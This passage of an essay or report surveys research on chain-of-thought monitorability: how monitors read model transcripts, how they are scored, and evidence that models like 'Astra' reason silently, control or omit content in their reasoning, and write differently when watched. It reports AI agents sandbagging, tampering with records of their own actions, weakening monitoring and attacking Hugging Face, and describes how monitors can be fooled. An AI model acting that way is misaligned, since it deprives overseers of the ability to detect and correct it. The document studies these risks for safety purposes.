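The finding also counts against the argument from opacity, because silent reasoning has grown in commercial models as a by-product of predicting text, without anyone having to specify what any vector should contain.

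### Measuring whether the text gives a model away

The more a model can do without writing, the more it matters what its writing reveals. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how companies commonly have one model read another's transcripts, since no person could read them all.

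*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, introduced a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each of them, a monitor reads the transcript of another model and answers a question about its behaviour. The evaluations come in three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
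- Process evaluations test whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer, for example which of two methods it used.
- Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can tell that the result has some property, such as code that passes its tests by cheating.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly lets through:

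$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}.$$

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores 0, and one that flags half the work at random scores 0.25.

With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, the researchers found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. Models were usually easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only the actions. Reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability at the scale they studied. A developer could also replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which can match the larger model and is easier to monitor but needs more computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which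 summarises the work, warned in December 2025 that these results might not hold with further scaling or changes in training. Four months later, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets and the code for the score, so other groups can repeat the measurements.

In one benchmark from the time-horizon tests of Astra, the model had to spot sabotage in other agents' transcripts, with its threshold set to give false alarms on 1.5% of harmless ones. It caught 54% of the sabotage when it saw only the agents' actions and 99% when it also saw their written reasoning. GPT-5.5 caught 56% and 99%. No method of reading middle layers has come close to that improvement on a comparable task. But the result depends on agents writing about what they are doing, so it can't be extended to agents that have learned not to.

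Even informative text can be wasted on a poor monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, treat the chain of thought $C$ and the output $Y$ as random variables and consider their mutual information,

$$I(C;Y) = \sum_{c,y} p(c,y)\,\log\frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)},$$

which is zero if knowing the text tells you nothing about the output. They prove that monitoring can work only if this quantity is above zero, and that being above zero isn't enough. A monitor may fail to extract the information that is there, for instance because the model writes in a shorthand the monitor doesn't follow. Low scores on OpenAI's evaluations could therefore come from the monitor as well as from the text.

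### A partial record of the reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. An unfaithful one can still help a monitor, because the monitor only needs a clue. But the case against trusting the text starts with doubts about its faithfulness. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* argues that the reasoning usually happens in the hidden states, and much of the evidence from deployed models fits that view. Astra can solve hard competition problems without writing any text. When it writes out a solution to a problem that hard, nobody can be sure that the text led to the answer. The model may have had the answer early and written a plausible derivation afterwards.

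The best reply is that hard tasks still need written reasoning. If a problem has more dependent steps than fit into one pass, an ordinary transformer has to write some of them down. This argument is about what the model can do, so it doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

In experiments with hints, Emmons and colleagues found that whether a model mentions a hint depends on how much work the hint requires. Dhoot reports in *Where does hint following and concealment arise* that this held in eleven models. Models readily follow a simple hint, even a wrong one, without needing to write anything. When using the hint takes substantial computation, they have to work through it in their chain of thought, where a monitor can see it.

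The reply gets weaker as silent reasoning gets stronger. If AISI's figures are right, Astra is the first model that can solve, without written working, a maths problem that takes a student 20 minutes. The harmful part of a task may also fit into a single pass even when the whole task is hard. An agent that spends hours on a piece of software must write a lot, but deciding to leave one bug unreported may take very few steps. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) takes between zero and three steps. He expects that undetectable sandbagging would take more, and that a model copying itself out of a company's computers would take many more. He admits these are guesses, but if they are right, both Sol and Astra could carry out the simplest kind of concealment without writing.

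The argument from necessity shows that a model must pass intermediate results through its text, but it doesn't show that the text states them in a way a reader would recognise. The reasoning that current models write is mostly readable because they learned to write from people. Whether it stays readable depends on training.

### Astra's decline

OpenAI confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour on the company's standard evaluations than earlier models' did. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has acknowledged a similar decline in Gemini 4 Argon, so looping in one company's model can't be the whole cause.

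The essay argues that OpenAI has no good substitute for written reasoning, because it doesn't yet use other techniques for looking inside the model, though it is investing in several. The author expects that within a year written reasoning will no longer do the job OpenAI now gives it. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, but the decline of written reasoning raises the value of tools such as the J-lens and Natural Language Autoencoders, which would need to work on the steps that no longer appear in the text.

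Text can also become less informative if the model chooses what goes into it. In March 2026, OpenAI published tests in which it told models to follow a rule about the content or form of their chain of thought. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, depending on the model. OpenAI took the low rates as good news, since a model that can't control its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with more post-training and longer thinking.

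The November study by Pachocki and colleagues, however, found that reinforcement learning and text from other models can both increase this control. This needn't conflict with the earlier finding, since the effect may depend on what a model is trained to do and when. But it does mean that nobody should count on further training to keep control low. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still couldn't do so reliably over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out without being told to.

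Models may also write differently when they think someone is reading. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in a test in 96% of the runs of one AISI evaluation, and that Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. Tests could therefore overstate or understate how monitorable models are in ordinary use. A model that suspects it is in a test might write more cautiously than usual, but it might also state that suspicion in plain English, as Gemini did.

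In adversarial tests, innocent-looking reasoning can make a monitor more likely to miss bad behaviour, as Brodsky reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026).

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected, but not that reading the text has stopped working. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions or to weaken the monitoring of internal work, and their reasoning was still transparent in those cases. The evaluation group METR found no evidence that any of them had altered the reasoning itself. Kahn also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who says chains of thought were one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's models came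 to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

### Training models to write more informatively

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output, measured by the mutual information above. The reward needs no labelled examples. It also needs no monitor, which matters because a model trained against a monitor may learn to fool it instead of learning to be open.

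They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to get past a monitor, and the third had changed after training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this kind of damage, the training also made unsafe replies easier to predict from the reasoning.

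This result is promising, but the reward measures how well the text predicts the output, and a chain of thought can do that without explaining anything. For example, the sentence "I will recommend the second supplier" makes the output perfectly predictable but gives no reasons for it. *Monitoring Monitorability* suggests also asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning it writes in reply, which improved detection too. However, a model that conceals its reasoning could do so again in its replies, and an honest model can report only what it is able to put into words. Neither method gives a monitor access to steps that a model completed without writing and cannot describe.
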